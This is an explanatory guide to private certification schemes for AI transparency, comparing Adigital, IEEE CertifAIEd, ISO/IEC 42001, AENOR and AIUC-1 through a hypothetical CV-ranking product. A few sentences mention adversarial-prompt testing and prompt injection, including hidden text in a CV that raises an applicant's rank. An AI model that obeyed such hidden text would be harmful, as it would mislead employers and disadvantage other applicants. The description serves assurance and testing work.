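# Algorithmic transparency certification: how private schemes assess AI systems and what their certificates are worth

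## What a transparency certificate is and who stands behind it

In algorithmic transparency certification, an independent body assesses an AI system, or the organisation behind it, against written criteria and issues a certificate if the system or organisation meets them. The criteria mostly concern what outsiders can learn about the system and who is responsible for its effects. Suppliers put the certificates in their sales material, buyers use them to choose between products, and public authorities sometimes take note of them. Most schemes are voluntary, and private bodies run many of them.

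The CV ranker is a hypothetical product that a job platform sells to employers. For each vacancy, it uses the uploaded CVs to score every jobseeker from 0 to 100 and sorts them by score. A recruiter then reads the CVs from the top of the list and often stops after about twenty. The platform trained the system on past hiring decisions and releases a new version every few months. Its brochure calls the ranker "transparent and accountable", but employers cannot check this because they see only the scores, not the model or the training data. Jobseekers see even less, and many do not know that they are scored.

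In January 2026, Erin Kistler and Sruti Bhaumik made similar complaints about a real product when they sued the hiring-software company Eightfold AI. Their filing, *Kistler et al. v. Eightfold AI Inc*, alleges that a hidden AI system rates jobseekers from 0 to 5 for employers. *Eightfold AI Sued Over 'Hidden' Reports on Job Applicants* (Bloomberg Government, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs also allege that jobseekers get no chance to correct inaccuracies.

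### Why a buyer wants an outside opinion

Suppose one supplier spends heavily on testing its ranking system for bias and a rival spends nothing, yet both make the same claims in their brochures. An employer who cannot tell the two systems apart will pay the same for either, so the careful supplier cannot recover the cost of its testing.

Akerlof (1970), in *The Market for "Lemons"*, worked this problem out for used cars. In the model, quality spreads evenly from 0 to 2. An owner values a car of quality x at x, and a buyer values it at 1.5x, so with full information every car could be sold at a price that benefits both. If only the owner knows x, owners will offer only the cars that are worth p or less to them at a price p. The average quality on offer is then p/2, so a buyer who pays p can expect a car worth only 1.5 × p/2, or 0.75p. This is true at every price, so nobody buys. Cutting the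 price lowers the average quality further, because the owners of the best remaining cars withdraw them.

Akerlof's model is deliberately extreme, and real markets for AI have not vanished in this way. *Closing the AI Trust Gap* (Papakonstantinou, Canca and colleagues, 2026) applies a milder version to AI, in which buyers discount every claim equally. It cites a survey of 56 venture-capital practitioners in which 73% agreed that companies with stronger responsible-AI practices are likely to do better financially, but only 14% rated their own ability to assess the risks as good. The sample is small and the paper argues for certification, but the gap between the two figures is wide.

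Akerlof lists guarantees, brand names and licensing as other market remedies for this problem. A brand works because disappointed customers can stop buying, but they must first notice that the product has failed them. An employer whose ranker ranks good candidates too low never meets the people it missed. Cihon, Kleinaltenkamp and colleagues (2021), in *AI Certification*, borrow two terms from management research for qualities that are hard for customers to observe. Credence attributes, such as bias, show up only as trends over many observations. Potemkin attributes, such as whether the supplier tested the ranker before release, cannot be seen from outside however long one watches. An organised third party can collect enough observations to assess credence attributes and obtain inside information about Potemkin attributes.

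Papakonstantinou and colleagues give two reasons why it isn't enough for suppliers to publish everything voluntarily. A firm that discloses its system's weaknesses gives competitors and plaintiffs' lawyers information they can use against it, while a rival that stays silent takes no such risk. And because nobody has verified the disclosure, readers trust it only to a limited extent.

Akerlof's numbers give a rough idea of what a certificate could change, though Akerlof did not do this calculation. Suppose a certifier examines every product and marks those with quality above 1. The average quality of the marked products is 1.5, so buyers will pay up to 2.25 for one. Even the owner of the best product, who wants at least 2, will sell, so all the marked products can be sold. Now suppose the certifier also marks some products that do not meet the criterion, drawn evenly from the lower half. Each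 of these false passes lowers the average. Once they exceed one sixth of all certificates, buyers will no longer pay 2, and the best suppliers begin to leave again. The exact fraction depends on the invented numbers, but in general a certifier can make a fair number of mistakes and still be useful, until errors become so common that the best suppliers gain nothing from certification.

Akerlof made the same point about schools, which certify their pupils' abilities: the certifying establishment "must be credible". Energy labels on appliances show that a label can earn such credibility. In *Market Development* (2024), the US telecommunications agency NTIA cites the ENERGY STAR label as a success and names legitimacy and credibility as a major challenge for any AI equivalent. The comparison somewhat understates the difficulty of certifying AI, because a laboratory can measure a refrigerator's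 electricity use in agreed units, but no comparable unit exists for fairness in hiring.

### Declarations, audits, certificates

Most of the vocabulary comes from *Conformity assessment* (2020), in which the International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission (ISO/IEC) defined the terms that testing and inspection bodies use across industries. An attestation is a statement that an object has been shown to meet stated requirements. It is called a declaration, or self-declaration, when the supplier issues it about its own product, and a certification when an independent body issues it. The platform's brochure is at best a weak declaration, because it names no requirements.

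An audit examines evidence against criteria set in advance. It ends in a report, which need not lead to a certificate. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024) notes that people have applied the word "audit" to many different kinds of algorithm evaluation. The paper argues that an external audit should reach a definite outcome, such as pass or fail, so that others can act on it. Many published "AI audits" would not meet that test, so anyone who receives one should check that it contains a verdict before relying on it.

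Accreditation is a formal finding that a certifier is competent and impartial. It does not show that any particular ranking system is sound.

The terms first, second and third party can confuse readers because ISO/IEC and researchers on AI auditing often define them differently. ISO/IEC classifies assessments by whose interest the assessor serves. A first-party assessment is done by the supplier or by a consultant working under the supplier's control. A second-party assessment is done by someone with a user's interest in the product, such as a purchaser. A third-party assessor is independent of the supplier and has no user interest in the product. Researchers on AI auditing often classify auditors by contract instead. *Addressing the regulatory gap* (2024) defines a second-party auditor as one who has a contract with the developer and a third-party auditor as one who does not.

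| Who examines the CV ranker | ISO/IEC | *Addressing the regulatory gap* |
|---|---|---|
| The platform's own staff | First party | First party |
| A consultant whom the platform hires and directs | First party | Second party |
| An independent certifier whom the platform pays | Third party | Second party |
| A consumer group with no contract | Second party | Third party |

The last two rows are opposites. A supplier can truthfully advertise a "third-party assessment" in the ISO sense to a reader who takes it to mean that the supplier did not pay the assessor. Researchers also disagree about the terms. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) calls a hired independent auditor "external" and keeps "third-party" for auditors whom the audited organisation did not hire. *Outsider Oversight* (2022) follows a convention closer to ISO's, but adds that a contractor's audit may not count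 as external oversight because of who pays for it. Ordinary certification is third-party assessment under the ISO/IEC definition, which allows the supplier to pay the assessor. It is safer to ask who hired the assessor than to rely on the label.

### Who stands behind the certificate, and who pays

A typical certificate involves four parties. The scheme owner writes the criteria and the rules. The certifier assesses the product or organisation and decides whether to issue the certificate. The accreditation body checks the certifier. The applicant is the organisation that wants the certificate, which in the example is the job platform, not the job seekers.

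ISO/IEC allows the scheme owner to be a trade association, a government authority or the certifier itself. ISO writes widely used standards but issues no certificates, so no company can truthfully say that ISO has certified it. National bodies usually accredit the certifiers. Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Artificial Intelligence Certification* (2024), the report of an expert working group, gives the Standards Council of Canada and the United Kingdom Accreditation Service (UKAS) as examples. Since 1 January 2026, a single organisation, Global Accreditation Cooperation, has managed the arrangements by which accreditation bodies recognise one another's work, according to UKAS's *Celebrating the launch of Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated*.

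Accreditation is not compulsory, so a certifier can issue certificates without it. ISO cautions that an unaccredited certifier is not necessarily disreputable. However, no outside body has confirmed its competence, so buyers must judge that for themselves.

Generally, the platform pays the certifier for the assessment, and the certifier pays the accreditation body to examine it. The certifier may also pay the scheme owner to use the criteria. The employer, who relies on the certificate, pays only indirectly, through the price of the ranker. Jobseekers, who have most to lose from a false pass, neither pay nor choose the certifier. The certifier's customer is therefore the platform, which wants a favourable result. This conflict of interest is worse when one body holds several roles. Cihon and colleagues describe a planned Danish labelling programme in which a single organisation, funded by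 certification fees, would set the criteria, review the applications and carry out the limited audits.

The Schwartz Reisman Institute report stresses that nobody in the certification chain will invest without some prospect of demand. Malta's government opened a voluntary certification programme for AI systems, run by a dedicated regulator, in the summer of 2020, but Cihon and colleagues found that no one had applied by May 2021.

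### Person, organisation or system

The seal on a website rarely makes clear what the certificate covers. The same platform could display three certificates that cover things with little in common.

A certificate might belong to a person, such as the platform's lead engineer, who passed an examination in AI ethics. It is evidence of what the engineer knew on the day, but not that the ranker this engineer built is fair. The bar for such certificates can also be modest. Finland's public course Elements of AI, which is an introduction and not professional training, requires participants to complete 90% of the exercises and score 50% on those they attempt. Cihon and colleagues rate certificates for individuals low on accuracy, partly because methods in the field change quickly and the knowledge becomes outdated.

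Another might be a management-system certificate, which concerns how the organisation governs its AI work. The "system" here is the organisation's policies, responsibilities and reviews, not its software. The certifier checks, for instance, that the platform assesses risks before each release and that a named manager signs the assessment. An employer can't infer from this that the ranker treats older candidates fairly, because the manager may have read about a disparity, judged it tolerable and signed. Such certificates still carry some information. Cihon and colleagues cite studies of ISO 14001, a standard for environmental management, which found that certified firms more often had the practices in place and that firms with the practices performed better environmentally. These are correlations, and better-run firms may be more likely to apply.

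A system certificate covers one AI system in a stated version and use. It comes closest to what the employer wants to know, but the usual error is to apply it to other versions or uses. Suppose the certifier examined version 3 of the ranker on English-language CVs for warehouse jobs, but the employer now runs version 5 on applications for nursing posts. Both the new version and the new use fall outside what ISO/IEC calls the certificate's "scope of attestation".

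### Documented, explained and still unfair

Transparency means that adequate information about a system's purpose, data, design, limits and use is available to those who need it. Explainability is the ability to give understandable reasons for a particular output. Accountability means that named people answer for the system's effects and can be made to correct them. *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), part of a framework that the US standards agency NIST is now revising, makes similar distinctions. It uses transparency for what happened in the system, explainability for how the system reached a decision, and a third term, interpretability, for why it reached that decision and what the output means to the user. A jobseeker usually asks "how" and "why" as one question, so the broader definition of explainability given above is more practical.

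Having one of the three does not guarantee the others. The platform might publish a thorough account of its training data and still be unable to tell Ms Jones why she scored 41. It might explain the score well but have nobody with the authority to change it. NIST holds that accountability presupposes transparency, which seems right, since people can't be held to account for something nobody can see. But a system can be transparent without anyone being accountable for it.

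The platform could get full marks on all three and still be unfair or unsafe. Its documentation might state that the ranker learned from ten years of hiring decisions and that gaps in employment lower the score. The platform might tell Ms Jones that a fourteen-month gap lowered hers, and a named director might handle appeals and correct factual errors within a week. But the gap is real, so there would be nothing to correct. If employers in those ten years marked down people who had stopped work to care for children, the ranker would continue to do so, even though the platform had disclosed the penalty for gaps. The documentation might also disclose a safety problem, such as that hidden text in a CV can push its author up the list, and that disclosure would count towards transparency.

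Published fairness figures can be true and still mislead. Suppose 1,000 women and 1,000 men apply, and the ranker shortlists 300 of each. The platform accurately reports a rate of 30% for both groups. But if 400 people in each group are over 45, and the ranker shortlists 60 of these women and 120 of these men, older women reach the shortlist half as often as older men. The overall rates don't show this gap because younger women were shortlisted more often than younger men.

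Something like this appears to have happened in practice. *Applied and Filtered* (2026) audited a public employment agency's recruitment process by following candidates through its stages. According to *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of the field, the audit covered about 497,000 pairings of candidates with vacancies from 2017 to 2022, and overall parity masked disparities by salary, by age and by combinations of characteristics. The records lacked candidates' qualifications and employers' later decisions, so the audit could not separate the software's contribution from that of the staff or the data.

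If a scheme's criteria require only documentation, reasons and a responsible director, a certifier who passes the CV ranker for meeting them has made no error. The problem is that an applicant can meet the criteria without achieving what the scheme was for, which Cihon and colleagues call means-ends decoupling. The documentation is still useful. NIST observes that a transparent system is not necessarily accurate, secure or fair, but that it is hard to find out whether an opaque one is.

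## Choosing a scheme: what the main ones examine

A supplier's choice of scheme determines what the certifier examines. Adigital's Algorithmic Transparency Certificate and the IEEE CertifAIEd mark each cover a single AI system and rely mostly on documents that the applicant supplies. ISO/IEC 42001 is a standard for how an organisation manages its AI. AIUC-1 is for AI agents, which carry out tasks, such as issuing a refund after a complaint, as well as answer questions. Testers attack the agent before the company behind AIUC-1 certifies it.

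### Adigital's certificate

Adigital, the Spanish Association for the Digital Economy, is a non-profit trade association with more than 500 member companies. Its certificate grew out of *A.I.: transparency and ethics certifications* (2022), a review it wrote with the research team of the Eticas Foundation, a Spanish organisation that studies how algorithms affect people. The two organisations wanted to create their own certificate but found few models to copy. Two of the four existing programmes in the review certified individuals rather than systems.

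They chose to start with transparency partly because companies could accept it. To judge how well a model performs, an assessor needs details of its data and parameters, which the company may regard as its competitive advantage. The review argues that a description of the service's architecture is enough for a first look at the risks. Such a description also shows where problems are likely, so auditors can focus on those areas. The review questions the value of simply publishing source code. When Elon Musk promised to open up Twitter's algorithms in 2022, experts pointed out that the code would not show how the models had been trained or evaluated.

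The review calls transparency a precursor to ethical and impact assessment and accepts that a transparent system can still be unfair. An employer who reads the certificate as a finding of fairness is therefore relying on an assurance its designers never gave.

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, describes the process in *Algorithmic Transparency Certification for Artificial Intelligence Systems*, part of its online catalogue of tools for trustworthy AI. The applicant answers a questionnaire in six domains: data sources, datasets, model building and selection, processing and minimisation of harm, security and access to information, and monitoring after deployment. For the CV ranker, the platform would presumably have to explain where its past hiring decisions came from, how it selected and cleaned them, and why it chose this type of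 model. It would also have to describe how it checks for harm to applicants, who can open the CVs and scores, and how it monitors the ranker once employers are using it.

The applicant uploads its evidence to an online platform, which it can keep using as an organised data room for later assessments. The catalogue entry mentions no step in which Adigital runs test cases through the system. The applicant gathers any evidence about how the system behaves.

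Adigital conceived the scheme as early preparation for the EU AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, which was still a proposal in 2022. The catalogue entry is unclear about how closely the scheme is now tied to the Act. According to it, the current version follows the Act's transparency and explainability requirements clause by clause, but the certificate has also become neutral between jurisdictions so that companies outside the EU can use it, and the requirements specific to the Act are now in the user guidelines. A buyer who cares about the Act should ask whether the assessment covered those guidelines.

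Several certificate holders have systems that closely resemble the CV ranker. The OECD's *Adigital's Algorithmic Transparency Certificate*, an older catalogue entry, lists three use cases. How You Match is a feature of the job board InfoJobs, which in 2022 registered more than 125 million applications for 2.7 million vacancies, or about 46 for each. Shakers, a Spanish start-up, uses its system to match freelancers to companies' projects. Smart Ranker, from Universia, part of the Santander banking group, helps to select candidates for scholarships. Adigital's annual report, *Memoria 2024*, adds a generative AI chatbot from the travel site Destinia. The energy supplier Holaluz also holds a certificate.

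Shakers gave the fullest account of going through certification, in the OECD's *Shakers' AI Matchmaking System* (2024). Its system proposes at most three freelancers for each project, based on their experience, skills and behaviour on the site, such as recent searches. A freelancer ranked fourth is left out, much like a jobseeker ranked too low for the recruiter to read. Adigital certified the system in 2023. Shakers reports that the evaluation exposed weaknesses in its protocols and in its communication with the people affected. Shakers also says it valued having an outside expert, but it mentions no change in which freelancers the system recommends.

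Certification took Shakers considerable work, even though it already had good documentation. Shakers warns that similar companies will struggle to find the staff time, and that certification may force changes to a live product. It also wanted a clearer explanation of where the certificate overlaps with the AI Act and data protection law. Shakers was a satisfied customer writing for a public catalogue, so its complaints are more informative than its praise.

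Few companies have been certified. *Memoria 2024* lists three, plus another 18 in contact with Adigital or at the presentation stage. The figure of three may cover only that year, since Shakers already had its certificate in 2023. Even a total of five or six would equal only about 1% of the number of Adigital's members. *Memoria 2025* gives no count, and Adigital's pages on the certificate name no new holder. So the scheme is active, but a buyer is unlikely to find two competing products that both hold the certificate.

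Adigital's 2024 report also describes the certificate as "recognised" by the OECD, which overstates the OECD's role. Both catalogue entries carry a disclaimer that the tools are "not vetted or endorsed by the OECD or its member countries". The catalogue shows that the scheme exists and who has described using it, but the OECD has not checked the quality of the assessments.

Most of the recent expansion has been in Latin America, where Adigital runs the IAméricas programme with BID Lab, the innovation arm of the Inter-American Development Bank. In 2025 the programme began the first pilots of the certificate, with the Brazilian start-up hub Cubo Itaú and a large firm that Adigital does not name. The regional version puts more weight on an organisation's capacity for transparency, which makes it somewhat more like a management-system certificate. Adigital reports that more than 1,300 companies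 have registered with IAméricas, but registration is separate from certification.

### IEEE CertifAIEd

IEEE is an international association of engineers that writes technical standards. Its CertifAIEd programme has four sets of criteria, or "suites", covering transparency, accountability, algorithmic bias and privacy. The name is used for both a qualification for individuals and a certificate for products. Only the product certificate is relevant here, so a buyer who sees the name on a website should first check which one it refers to.

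IEEE's *AI Ethics Certification* sets out four phases. In the enquiry, an authorised assessor and the applicant agree which product to assess, how it operates, and the scope and budget. In ethical profiling, they identify which human values the product affects and how strongly. This profile determines which suites apply, so the applicant has a say in what it will have to prove.

In the assessment phase, the assessor gives the applicant the criteria and explains what they require. The applicant collects evidence for each criterion, and the assessor comments on it. The applicant then writes a "Case for Ethics", which sets out how the product meets every applicable criterion, with the evidence attached.

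In the last phase, an authorised certifier separate from the assessor reviews the Case for Ethics and the related material. The certifier writes a report, which may suggest improvements, and issues the certificate if the review confirms the results. IEEE then lets the applicant display the mark and adds the product to a public registry.

It is sensible to separate the assessor from the certifier, because an assessor who has spent weeks helping an applicant improve its evidence is badly placed to reject it. But the certifier works mainly from a file that the applicant wrote with the assessor's help, and IEEE's description includes no step that requires either of them to run the system. If the platform never tested its ranker on older women, the certifier would have to notice that the test was missing.

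The best-documented case comes from Vienna, where IEEE tried out the process with Wiener Stadtwerke, a city-owned utility group. Its energy company received more than 1,000 customer emails a day, and staff had to skim each one and assign it to one of about 15 categories. At just under 30 seconds an email, this took one person's entire working day. The group trained a classifier to do the sorting, using several hundred thousand emails that staff had already categorized.

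According to IEEE's account of the pilot, written by a data scientist at the group, a panel of five experts first learned about the classifier, its training data and its effects on staff. The panel then considered 26 values, including dignity, trust and the avoidance of discrimination, and rated how likely the classifier was to undermine each. It judged the overall risk to be low and accountability to be the most relevant suite. Because the risk was low, the group had to address only part of that suite, and IEEE gave it a list of 43 criteria.

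This seems reasonable for an email classifier. A misfiled email goes to the wrong team, but a person still reads it. If the CV ranker puts a good candidate in 300th place, probably nobody will read that CV. The same method ought to give the ranker a much worse rating for discrimination and trigger the bias suite.

IEEE presents Vienna as the first city in the world to earn its AI ethics mark, but the panel examined one email classifier at one utility group, chiefly for accountability. The mark is not a judgement on how Vienna uses AI in general, or even a finding that the classifier is free of bias.

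IEEE also offers a lesser mark with a confusingly similar name. Under its assessment licensing programme, an individual assessor does what IEEE calls a basic review, and the product can then carry the logo "assessed with IEEE CertifAIEd". IEEE states that these reviews do not meet the requirements for certification, and it lists the products in a separate registry. The company pays $499 a year for the listing and can later upgrade to full certification for $2,999, less the listing fee. The cost of going straight to certification depends on the product's size and scope. The programme has 2026 prices, so IEEE still runs the scheme.

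### Certificates for organisations

ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, is a standard for certifying an organisation's AI management system. It requires policies, named responsibilities, risk assessments and assessments of how the organisation's AI systems affect people. An annex lists controls, and the organisation must state which of them it applies and justify leaving out the rest. Companies that only use AI can also be certified, so both the employer and the platform could seek a certificate.

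The Cloud Security Alliance's *What to Expect in the ISO 42001 Certification Process* summarises the two stages of the audit. In stage 1, the certifier reviews the management system's documents and design. In stage 2, it checks whether the system works in practice. The certificate lasts three years, with yearly audits in between.

At stage 1, the auditor might ask for the platform's written procedure for assessing how a new version of the CV ranker affects applicants. At stage 2, the auditor might ask for records from recent releases and interview the people who signed them. An auditor could complete both stages without putting a single CV through the ranker. If the platform sells ten AI products, the auditor will probably look closely at only a few, and the ranker may not be among them.

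This type of certificate has an advantage for a product that changes every few months. It covers the procedure that every version has to go through, so a new version of the ranker stays within its scope. Its certifiers are also the most closely supervised. Many hold accreditation for the standard, and since 2025 a companion standard has set requirements for their competence and impartiality, as iTeh's *ISO/IEC 42006:2025* explains.

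AENOR, a large Spanish certifier, has a newer certificate that also covers organisations. AENOR's *Certificado de Conformidad Compromiso con la IA Responsable* (2025), numbered 0001, went to Red.es, a Spanish public body that promotes digital technology. It runs from 23 December 2025 to 23 December 2028 and attests to Red.es's commitments when it acquires, develops or uses "any" AI system within its remit. Because that wording is so broad, the certificate can establish little about one particular system. AENOR wrote the private specification and also decides who meets it.

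### AIUC-1 and the testing of agents

The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a US start-up that sells insurance for AI agents, launched AIUC-1 in 2025. Lenny Zeltser, a security executive, reviewed it in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*. AIUC-1 has more than 50 controls in six domains: data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability, and society.

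The applicant first chooses which agent to have assessed. The Cloud Security Alliance reports that companies with several agents typically start with the riskiest one, and that the assessment takes most of them four to eight weeks. AIUC's staff look for gaps and help the applicant close them, and then an AIUC-accredited auditor examines the evidence. For example, BSI's *AIUC Agentic AI Certification* offers an audit of the applicant's governance, policies and operational controls. Sensiba, an accounting firm with provisional accreditation, describes a review of production code, configuration and logs.

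AIUC carries out the technical tests itself. According to Sensiba, these involve thousands of adversarial prompts, which are inputs written to make the agent misbehave. In one well-known attack, prompt injection, someone hides instructions in material that the agent will read. CompliancePoint's *What is AIUC-1* says that third parties must test the agent at least every three months for harmful outputs, including bias, deception and high-risk advice, and for answers outside its intended scope. The certificate is valid for 12 months, according to *AIUC-1 Certification* by Fin, a company whose customer-service agent holds one.

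AIUC-1 has the most frequent tests of the schemes discussed here, but it has gaps. Zeltser points out that it does not define "AI agent", so the vendor decides what counts as one and which tools and data flows the assessment includes. He also notes that documents alone can satisfy some controls in the safety and society domains. Because the certificate reflects only the annual audit, he advises buyers to ask for the latest quarterly retest results. AIUC also has a conflict of interest, because it writes the standard, runs the tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance.

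AIUC-1 is growing faster than Adigital's certificate. KPMG lists Fin, the legal-software company Harvey and the app builder Lovable among the holders. KPMG's own certificate covers only aIQ Capture, an agent that interviews KPMG staff to record what they know. Aisha Tahirkheli of KPMG told CFO Dive that certification is "evidence of rigor" but does not eliminate risk. The financial software company BlackLine announced its certificate in November 2026 (Bramwell, 2026, *BlackLine Achieves AIUC-1 Certification*).

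A month earlier, AIUC had partnered with AICPA, the professional body for US accountants. AICPA governs SOC 2, a type of report in which an accounting firm examines a service company's general controls, such as those over data security. The Professions Cloud's *AICPA's New AI Assurance (SOC 2 + AIUC-1)* (2026) describes a joint offering that combines SOC 2 with AIUC-1, so that a buyer learns about both the vendor's controls and the agent's behaviour. Bramwell's *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification* (2026) reports that the partners call it the first comprehensive independent review of the business risk from AI systems and agents. Harm to people who are not the vendor's customers, such as a jobseeker whom a ranker wrongly places near the bottom, may never show up as a business risk.

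### The schemes compared

According to Adigital's 2022 review, the Responsible AI Institute's scheme focused on human resources, financial services, healthcare and procurement. The focus on human resources would make it an obvious candidate for the CV ranker, but the table leaves it out. The review's description may be out of date, so anyone interested should ask the institute whether it still certifies systems, and should not treat a certificate from that period as current unless it has a valid date on it.

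Where a cell says "ask", a buyer should get the answer in writing from the scheme owner or the certifier.

| Scheme | Object | Criteria public? | Behaviour tested? | Who decides | Validity | Public register? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adigital | One AI system | The six domains are; ask for the questionnaire | No test in the OECD's description | Adigital | Ask | Three cases in the OECD catalogue; ask for a full list |
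| IEEE CertifAIEd (product) | One product, service or system | In outline; the assessor supplies the set for each product | Only through the applicant's evidence | An IEEE certifier, separate from the assessor | Ask | Yes |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | An organisation's management of AI | Yes, for a fee | Not required | A certifier, often accredited | Three years, with yearly audits | Ask the certifier |
| AIUC-1 | One AI agent, which the vendor selects | Yes | Yes, at least every three months | AIUC | 12 months | Ask |
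| AENOR | An organisation's commitments on AI | Private specification; ask | No particular system in scope | AENOR | Three years | Ask |

### A scheme for the CV ranker

The employer wants to know whether the current version of the ranker treats applicants fairly in the jobs it is hiring for, and whether somebody will take responsibility for mistakes. ISO/IEC 42001 and AENOR's certificate cannot settle this, because both concern the organisation rather than the ranker. Both could still be worth having, and ISO/IEC 42001 might even be the better first purchase if the platform had many AI products and large corporate customers.

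AIUC-1 has the best testing, but it is a poor fit for the current ranker, which only scores and sorts applicants and leaves the rest to a recruiter. Testing for prompt injection would be useful, since an applicant can hide text in a CV. Unfair ranking is harder to catch with adversarial prompts, because it shows only when someone compares the scores of many applicants. AIUC's testers do look for bias, so the platform could ask whether they would compare scores this way. If a later version rejected applicants and wrote to them without a recruiter, the case for AIUC-1 would be much stronger.

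That leaves Adigital and IEEE. IEEE's product certification is the better choice for the CV ranker because it has a separate suite for algorithmic bias, whereas Adigital's certificate mainly covers transparency. IEEE's certifier is also not the assessor who helped prepare the file, and an employer can look up the result in a registry. Adigital is a reasonable starting point for a Spanish start-up with thin documentation. It has certified at least three systems that match or rank people, more than we can confirm for any other scheme here.

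The choice is worthwhile only if the platform gets the first two phases right. In the enquiry, it should agree a scope that names the version of the ranker and the kinds of job and CV covered. The profile should include the full bias, transparency and accountability suites, and probably privacy too, since the ranker processes every applicant's CV. An assessment like Vienna's, on part of one suite, would not address the employer's main question.

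IEEE's process does not guarantee an independent test of the rankings, so the platform should also pay for one and include the full results in the Case for Ethics. The test will add to the cost and may reveal a disparity that delays the certificate. An employer comparing two rankers with the same mark should ask for those results before anything else in the file.

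## Turning a principle into criteria and judging the evidence

People can easily agree that the CV ranker should be transparent because the word is too vague to require anything specific. An assessor needs a requirement that the ranker either meets or fails, and a list of the evidence that would show which. Many of the choices involved in writing these are about whose interests count as well as about technique.

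### Values, criteria, indicators and observables

The AI Ethics Impact Group's *From Principles to Practice* (2020) offers one method, the VCIO model. VDE, a German association of electrical engineers, and the Bertelsmann Stiftung, a foundation, led the group. The letters stand for the model's four levels:

1. A value is a general concern, such as transparency.
2. A criterion defines when a system fulfils or violates the value. One criterion for transparency is that the supplier discloses where its data came from.
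3. An indicator is a sign that the criterion is met, since an assessor usually can't observe this directly. The group phrases indicators as questions, such as whether the supplier has documented the data's origin.
4. Observables are the possible answers, from best to worst. Here they run from comprehensive logs of all training and operating data, through a mere summary of data use, to no logs at all.

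The group stresses that nobody can deduce the lower levels from the higher ones. In its example, people who drink from a lake and people who fish in it both want good water quality, but a low phosphate level suits the drinkers better than the fish. Somebody has to decide which use matters before a phosphate reading can count as good or bad. The CV ranker raises the same problem. An employer may call it transparent if recruiters can see why a candidate came first, while a jobseeker wants to know why she came 300th.

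VDE later published a more detailed version, *VCIO based description of systems for AI trustworthiness characterisation* (Hauschke and Hildebrandt, 2022), with contributors from companies such as Siemens and SAP. It has separate indicators for the people who use a system and the people it affects. For the ranker, the users are recruiters and the affected people are jobseekers. The supplier earns the top grade on the jobseekers' indicator if it based its explanations on jobseekers' feedback, for instance by testing drafts with them. It earns a lower grade if it designed the explanations without their input, and the lowest if it did not adapt the explanations to them.

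This is far more usable than "be transparent", but the indicator rewards a supplier for involving jobseekers and does not measure how many of them understand the result. A platform could test its explanations, adopt a few suggestions and claim the top grade while most applicants still misread their scores.

### IEEE's drivers and inhibitors

IEEE's transparency specification, part of its CertifAIEd programme, starts from what helps or hinders transparency in an organisation. It names six drivers:

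- the organisation's governance and maturity
- clarity about how the system operates
- users' awareness that they are dealing with AI
- confidence in the system's behaviour
- users' control and opportunities for feedback
- efforts to uphold transparency throughout the system's life

The three inhibitors of transparency are concealment of a system's side effects, fear of liability and protection of trade secrets. Assessing inhibitors separately makes sense because a platform might have excellent documentation rules but also a legal department that deletes anything a plaintiff could use.

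Each driver and inhibitor has its own requirements. For each requirement, the specification states whether it is mandatory or recommended, who must meet it and how to score it. The specification also lists the evidence to supply for each driver or inhibitor as a whole. The full criteria have three levels of detail. IEEE publishes only the first, which contains 28 requirements, 26 of them mandatory. The risk profile drawn up at the start of the process determines how many of the full criteria apply, and a high-impact system must meet all of them.

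Under the driver on awareness, for example, users must be able to challenge the system's decisions "effectively and efficiently". The evidence for this is a mechanism for challenging them. The published text does not define "effectively" or "efficiently", so a lenient assessor could accept an online form that nobody answers.

The evidence list is often more informative than the requirement. Under the control and feedback driver, the supplier must avoid bias and discrimination in the system's architecture. The listed evidence includes consent records, opt-out provisions and the names of major shareholders, but no comparison of results between groups of people. The unpublished levels may close this gap, and IEEE has a separate suite for bias. Still, an employer who saw only that the ranker had met this requirement would learn little about how it treats older women.

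The published stakeholder groups also don't fit the ranker well. They include developers, operators, regulators and end users, but not the people others use the system to judge. A scheme for hiring software needs to name job applicants as stakeholders.

### One criterion from wording to verdict

Suppose a scheme owner wants jobseekers to know what determined their scores, and drafts this criterion: "Applicants shall be informed of the main factors in their score." The platform could comply with a web page stating that the ranker considers experience, skills and education. That would be true for every applicant, but it would not tell Ms Jones that she scored 41 because of a fourteen-month gap in her employment. The draft also does not specify when applicants must be told or whether the stated factors must be the real ones.

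A better version might read, "Within seven days of scoring, the platform sends every applicant, without being asked, the three factors that most affected that applicant's score, in terms the applicant can understand."

The assessor then asks for four things:

- the template for the notice and the rule by which the software picks the factors
- three months of scoring logs and delivery logs for the version under assessment
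- the notices for 100 applicants whom the assessor picks from the scoring log
- access to run altered CVs through the ranker

The assessor's choice of log matters. Everyone in the delivery log received a notice, so a sample from that log would never include the people the platform failed to notify.

The scheme owner also has to decide in advance what results are sufficient. For example, it might require that at least 98 of the 100 notices arrived on time, and that in at least 95 cases, changing the three named factors in the CV moved the score more than changing any others. These thresholds are policy choices, but how far a sample of 100 can support them is a statistical question.

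The platform does well on both counts, with 99 notices on time and 97 that name the right factors. Assessors must still judge whether applicants can understand the notices. Ms Jones's notice lists "skills match, sector experience, employment continuity". One assessor passes it because the factors are correct and in ordinary English. A colleague fails it because it doesn't show whether each factor helped or hurt, and Ms Jones may not realise that "employment continuity" refers to her gap.

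Both readings are reasonable, so the criterion is at fault. It uses the word "understand" but gives no observable for it. The scheme owner could add one by requiring that at least 16 of 20 jobseekers from outside the platform be able to point to the relevant part of the CV and tell whether it raised or lowered the score. If only 9 manage it, both assessors have to record a failure. A notice that says something like "A fourteen-month gap between jobs lowered your score" would probably fix the problem. The scheme owner should publish the new observable so that the next applicant knows about it before the assessment begins.

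### How much each kind of evidence is worth

A useful test of evidence is how easily the platform could have produced it if the platform's claim were false. The table applies this test to evidence for the criterion on main factors, weakest first.

| Evidence | Example for the CV ranker | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | A rule that applicants receive their main factors | It exists whether or not anyone follows it |
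| Interview | The support manager describes how notices go out | People describe the intended process, or forget |
| Record of practice | A signed release checklist with "notices tested" ticked | Staff can tick the box without testing |
| Log | Time-stamped entries for each score and notice | It can omit cases, and a notice can arrive on time with the wrong reasons |
| Direct test | The assessor alters a CV and compares the new score with the notice | It covers only the version and cases tested |

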